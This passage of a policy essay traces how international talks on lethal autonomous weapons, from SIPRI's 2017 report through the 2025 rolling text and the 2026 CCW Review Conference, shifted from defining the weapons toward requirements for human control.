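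Amoroso and Tamburrini admit that agreement does not extend to what human control should consist of, but they see some advantage in the ambiguity. People without technical knowledge can understand the phrase, and governments with different positions can use it to start negotiating. In *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, Ekelhof herself had found that the rival formulas had a lot in common and that most disputes were about marginal points.

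Sauer offers another defence, although he is writing about human dignity. International law already depends on concepts that lack exact definitions. It defines civilians only by what they are not, and commanders have to judge proportionality case by case because nobody can quantify it. The comparison supports the report's advice only partly, because lawyers and soldiers have long experience of applying those older concepts.

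The objection is therefore largely correct about the phrase, as the dispute between the Netherlands and Brazil had already shown. Still, this disagreement is more useful than the one over autonomy, because settling how long a machine may search, or what an operator must be able to see, would give commanders a rule to follow. Settling whether the machine is "autonomous" or "automated" would not tell them how to use it. SIPRI and the ICRC later took up this work, asking who should exercise control, over what, when and how (SIPRI 2020).

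### Does the ban lose its object?

Campaigners have reason to worry about losing a defined category of weapons to ban. A ban on "killer robots" has an obvious object, as do the bans on landmines and blinding lasers, but a duty to keep adequate control can sound like permission to carry on carefully. Sauer does not make this objection, but he prefers the word "regulation" to "ban" because he expects new law to require meaningful human control over force rather than prohibit a category of weapons. He grants that the two might be called "sides of the same coin" but insists that they are different approaches. He also considers this issue more abstract and diplomatically harder than a prohibition of anti-personnel mines.

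The category can also weaken a ban. In 2018 China, which supported a ban on using LAWS, listed five basic characteristics of such weapons. In the text reproduced by Taddeo and Blanchard, these included the absence of human control throughout the task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, and an ability to learn beyond human expectations. Under that description, a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

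A prohibition can also target a dangerous property, such as unpredictability. The ICRC (2026) wants a new instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. States would not have to decide whether a weapon is "fully" autonomous, but they would still have to agree on how much unpredictability is too much.

Shifting the talks to human control also preserves the moral case against autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that the arguments for human control largely coincide with those for a ban, namely that machines cannot comply with IHL, that nobody may be accountable for what they do, and that they violate human dignity. Sauer cites surveys by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in which opposition to these weapons rose from 56 per cent in 2016 to 61 per cent in 2018. The main reason people gave was the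 moral one that machines should not decide who lives and dies. They were objecting to handing over a decision, so states can write that objection into a rule about human control as well as into a ban. The shift may still be a political loss, because a slogan about robots is easier to campaign on than a standard for supervising them.

### "Never fully autonomous"

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people will always control weapons at some level. If writing the program counts as control, the claim is true of every weapon anyone could build. It is true even of a landmine, which Boulanin and Verbruggen use as an example of a machine that follows one simple rule, exploding if the weight on it is within a certain range. The person who laid the mine set its limits but cannot choose who steps on it.

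Governments have used similar reasoning to play down the problem. Israel told the GGE in 2018 that people would always be the ones using weapons, including LAWS, and that machines should not be described as "deciding" anything. According to DIIS, the United States and others similarly argue that there is little reason to fear losing control, because people program the weapon, select the types of target and decide when to deploy it. DIIS itself considered "creeping autonomy" more realistic, in which the line between human and machine action gradually blurs until it is hard to say when control has ceased to be meaningful. The ICRC (2021) describes the loss of control more specifically, saying that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time or place of the attack.

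Boulanin and Verbruggen followed the claim by asking what control people should keep and how to ensure that it remains adequate, so they did not mean it as reassurance. But in SIPRI's announcement of the report, Boulanin said that autonomy would "never completely replace" humans, and a government that opposed new rules could easily quote this as a reason to do nothing. The second recommendation would have been stronger without the claim. The Harpy's crew has a part in the attack, and states can ask whether that part is large enough without first agreeing that people will always have one.

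## How far did later talks follow the advice?

Within two years of SIPRI's report, the GGE had agreed on a principle about the human role, and by December 2025 it had a draft with detailed requirements for human control. But it also kept working on a description of the weapons themselves and adopted one in September 2026. Over the same years, SIPRI examined what people must do to keep control of a weapon that finds its own targets, a question that Boulanin and Verbruggen had left to the diplomats.

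### Three kinds of limit

In June 2019, SIPRI and the ICRC held a two-day workshop in Stockholm on the practical side of human control. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set out what came of it. They traced the user's uncertainty about the target, place and time to the way these weapons are triggered, which is by something in the surroundings. They concluded that armed forces need to combine three kinds of limit, which the radar-hunting aircraft over the inhabited town can illustrate:

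- **Limits on the weapon** restrict its targets, its task, the area and the time, and provide a way to shut it down. The crew could set the aircraft to search for ten minutes instead of six hours, and to disable itself if it found nothing.
- **Limits on the environment** keep the weapon away from civilians, or civilians away from the weapon. The commander could wait until everyone had left the town.
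- **Limits through human–machine interaction** let a person supervise and intervene. An operator who could see the block of flats next to the radar could call off the dive.

One kind of limit can partly make up for the failure of another. If jamming cuts the operator's link, as often happens in Ukraine, the time limit still applies. Under the paper's legal test, the user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them as international humanitarian law requires. This test is much more precise than "meaningful human control", though a cautious commander and a desperate one will probably disagree about what counts as reasonably certain. The paper added that ethics might require more, especially for weapons aimed at people.

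In the preface, SIPRI's director, Dan Smith, repeated the claim that autonomy will never completely remove people from decisions. But he also worried that these weapons put more distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences, which the claim doesn't address.

This framework still used categories of weapon alongside human control. Boulanin and colleagues expected new rules to work best if they combined limits on specific types of autonomous weapon, limits on how and where armed forces use them, and requirements for supervision.

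### Two imaginary loitering weapons

SIPRI's research in the following years found that states struggled to name limits in the abstract, because the right limit depends on the weapon and where it is used. The 2017 report had suggested case studies, including one on loitering weapons, largely for this reason. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) described SIPRI's own attempt at the exercise.

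By then, support was growing for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. In 2023, six states including the United States and the United Kingdom submitted draft articles containing prohibitions and other measures based on international humanitarian law, and a group of 14 states that no major military power led submitted a draft protocol. States still disagreed about what belonged in each tier.

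SIPRI invited military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents, along with experts from universities, civil society and the ICRC, to Stockholm in January 2024. They spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks to them. SIPRI asked them to consider two invented loitering weapons, the Alpha-100, which attacks armoured vehicles, and the Beta-100, which attacks people, and varied the designs and circumstances. The participants discussed which people and objects such weapons should never attack, whether armed forces could ever use them near civilians, and how predictable and controllable the weapons had to be.

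The participants shared the assumptions that armed forces must comply with IHL, somebody must answer for violations, and targeting decisions ultimately belong to people. They disagreed about what these assumptions implied, particularly for types of target, places of use and some methods of processing data. Many justified limits on ethical grounds but rarely explained those grounds in depth. Bruun suggested basing both tiers on "human agency", meaning a user's ability to reasonably anticipate and control what the weapon does. States would prohibit or restrict designs and uses that took this ability away.

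The exercise supports the 2017 advice about method. Bruun found that concrete scenarios helped participants avoid circular arguments about definitions and explain what worried them. But SIPRI was assessing its own exercise, and the participants were invited experts speaking off the record. Delegations following instructions from their governments might have been less open.

Bruun's study also begins with a working definition of autonomous weapons, for which it cites the 2017 report and the ICRC. It lists a proposal to ban "fully" autonomous weapons and restrict "partially" autonomous ones, a distinction that Boulanin and Verbruggen had tried to discourage diplomats from using seven years earlier.

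### From one sentence to a draft

The GGE affirmed 11 guiding principles in 2019. Under one of them, human–machine interaction should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law, IHL in particular. This gives little guidance, because armed forces have to obey the law anyway and the principle does not specify what an operator must know, see or be able to stop. The group more or less conceded this when it concluded the same year, as Boulanin and colleagues recorded, that the type and degree of interaction needed "further clarification".

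In 2023 the parties to the CCW told the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Netherlands chaired the work and from 2024 presented a draft known as the rolling text, which it revised as the talks went on. This history comes from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

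The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is far more specific than the 2019 principle. It requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve it. Under the draft, states should:

- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
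- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, including through learning in real time;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Most of these are what the 2020 report calls limits on the weapon. The draft covers the environment less fully and does not call on commanders to keep civilians out of the area or to operate only where there are none. On human–machine interaction, it calls for understandable interfaces, training, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much. All of these could have helped the Patriot crews in Iraq. But the draft does not require a person to approve or watch each attack. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can call back could satisfy the item on deactivation by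 destroying itself at the end of its flight.

The six-hour flight over the town could still be prohibited, because a separate provision bans using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The flight would probably fail that test, while a supervised ten-minute flight over empty sea would probably pass. The draft therefore distinguishes between two uses of the same aircraft, as Boulanin and Verbruggen had wanted.

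The draft includes provisions on control, but it opens by characterizing a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components that together can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts as such a system if a person sets the parameters of the target. The radar hunter, whose status under the American directive was unclear, would therefore count, because a commander who orders an attack on every radar in a valley has set the parameters and left the rest to the aircraft. The draft also allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and some air defences might one day be excluded.

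States worked on this wording and on human control together. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists revised versions of the draft's opening part on 3 and 4 September 2025 and the chair's further thoughts on the critical functions on 5 September. An earlier background paper from the chair covered both those functions and human judgement and control. Also on 5 September, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that took this view.

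### A definition after all

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted its final report by consensus. The report characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a set of weapons and other components, "operating together", that can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results without an operator stepping in.

Aurel Sari called the wording a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). He worried about the replacement of "functionally integrated" with "operating together", which is looser. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, the parts that find, check and strike a target may change from one attack to the next, and it may be impossible to establish in advance which combination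 is the weapon. The chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old. Sari expects the question to return in any future negotiations.

The diplomats had thus spent years on a definition, the task that Boulanin and Verbruggen advised them to put aside, and they finished it. The definition classifies weapons by the tasks they perform, which are close to the ICRC's critical functions. It does not rely on the idea of a fully autonomous machine. It does not require a weapon to understand its commander's intent, as Britain's old doctrine did, or to be able to learn beyond human expectations, as China's 2018 list did. It leaves the choice of what to prohibit to other provisions, which is the order of work that UNIDIR had recommended in 2017.

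Agreement on control seems to have been harder to keep. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, judged that the final report did not reflect all of the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, for the Spanish newspaper Público, wrote that the text defined the weapons but diluted control over them. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, wrote that American and Russian representatives had deleted or weakened widely supported provisions. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that, like Human Rights Watch, wants a treaty, so neither source is a neutral judge of how much the text lost. But if these accounts are broadly right, the 2017 report was too optimistic that agreement would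 come more easily once states discussed functions and the human role.

### Software that only advises

A text built around weapons that select and engage targets leaves out AI systems that advise the people who do the targeting.

Suppose software searches drone video and intercepted calls and lists forty buildings as likely command posts. An analyst approves each one in half a minute, and pilots bomb them. The software has done most of the selecting, but people approved and carried out every strike, so neither the December wording nor the September one would cover this case. IHL would still apply to the bombing, but the draft's extra requirements, including its measures against automation bias, would not. Yet the analyst may be no better able to question the list than the Patriot crews were to question what their screens showed.

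Bruun observed in 2024 that armed forces were already using AI in parts of the targeting process. Boulanin and Verbruggen had also asked the GGE to consider software that processes intelligence, and 50 of the armed systems in their survey only gave advice. The GGE followed them in judging weapons by function, but kept mainly to the functions that the ICRC considered critical. Sari's looser reading of "operating together" might cover some advisory software, but only where it feeds a network that includes a weapon able to attack without an operator.

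### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

The parties to the CCW had to decide what to do with the September text at their Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the responsible committee, suggested finishing in 2028 instead (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). By midweek, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

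Russia and the United States resisted new legal rules, and in October Løvold had expected them to push for voluntary measures and no firm deadline. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that the talks ran past their deadline on the Friday as negotiators considered a non-binding deal.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of that night. The states that wanted a treaty gave up "protocol" for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At around two in the morning, the proposed text would have had delegates "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mandate no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions,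 the two tiers of the two-tier approach.

The conference agreed to develop a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could take a more negative view of it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to start negotiating an agreement in 2026. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker language.

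In 2017, states that wanted to delay could argue that nobody had defined the weapons. By November 2026 the GGE had a characterization and a set of elements, and the dispute on the last night was about legal force. Talking about human control had helped to produce a text, but it did not get Russia to accept negotiations, and under the consensus rule Russia's refusal was enough to block them.

### Influence or coincidence?

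The talks moved in the direction that Boulanin and Verbruggen recommended, but that is weak evidence that their report influenced the talks. Nothing in the guiding principles, the rolling text or the accounts of the Review Conference shows that it changed any state's position. The rolling text cites no research, so the lack of a reference to SIPRI proves little. Governments' working papers would be a better place to look for evidence of influence. The United States and the United Kingdom both submitted papers on human–machine interaction in August 2018, nine months after the report appeared. But even a citation in a working paper would show only that officials had read the report.

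The timing is also evidence against a large effect. The GGE put human–machine interaction on its list for 2018 at a meeting that opened the week the report was launched, when few delegates can have had time to absorb it. Article 36, UNIDIR and the ICRC had been making similar arguments for years. Boulanin himself wrote in 2020, with co-authors, that the idea of human control entered the discussions early and shifted attention from technology and definitions to the role of people. They also listed proposals on human control from Article 36, the ICRC, the Australian government and others.

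The report's influence is much easier to show in SIPRI's own work than in the talks. Boulanin was first author on the 2020 study with the ICRC, and Bruun cited the 2017 report for a working definition and ran the kind of case study the report had called for. Because this continuity is within one institute, it isn't independent support for the report.

The Dutch government is the most plausible link between SIPRI and the GGE's rolling text. It helped pay for the 2017, 2020 and 2024 studies, and the Netherlands chaired the GGE while the group wrote the text. But the Dutch had also helped fund UNIDIR's 2014 project, where their diplomats could have found the argument for judging weapons by function three years before SIPRI published it.
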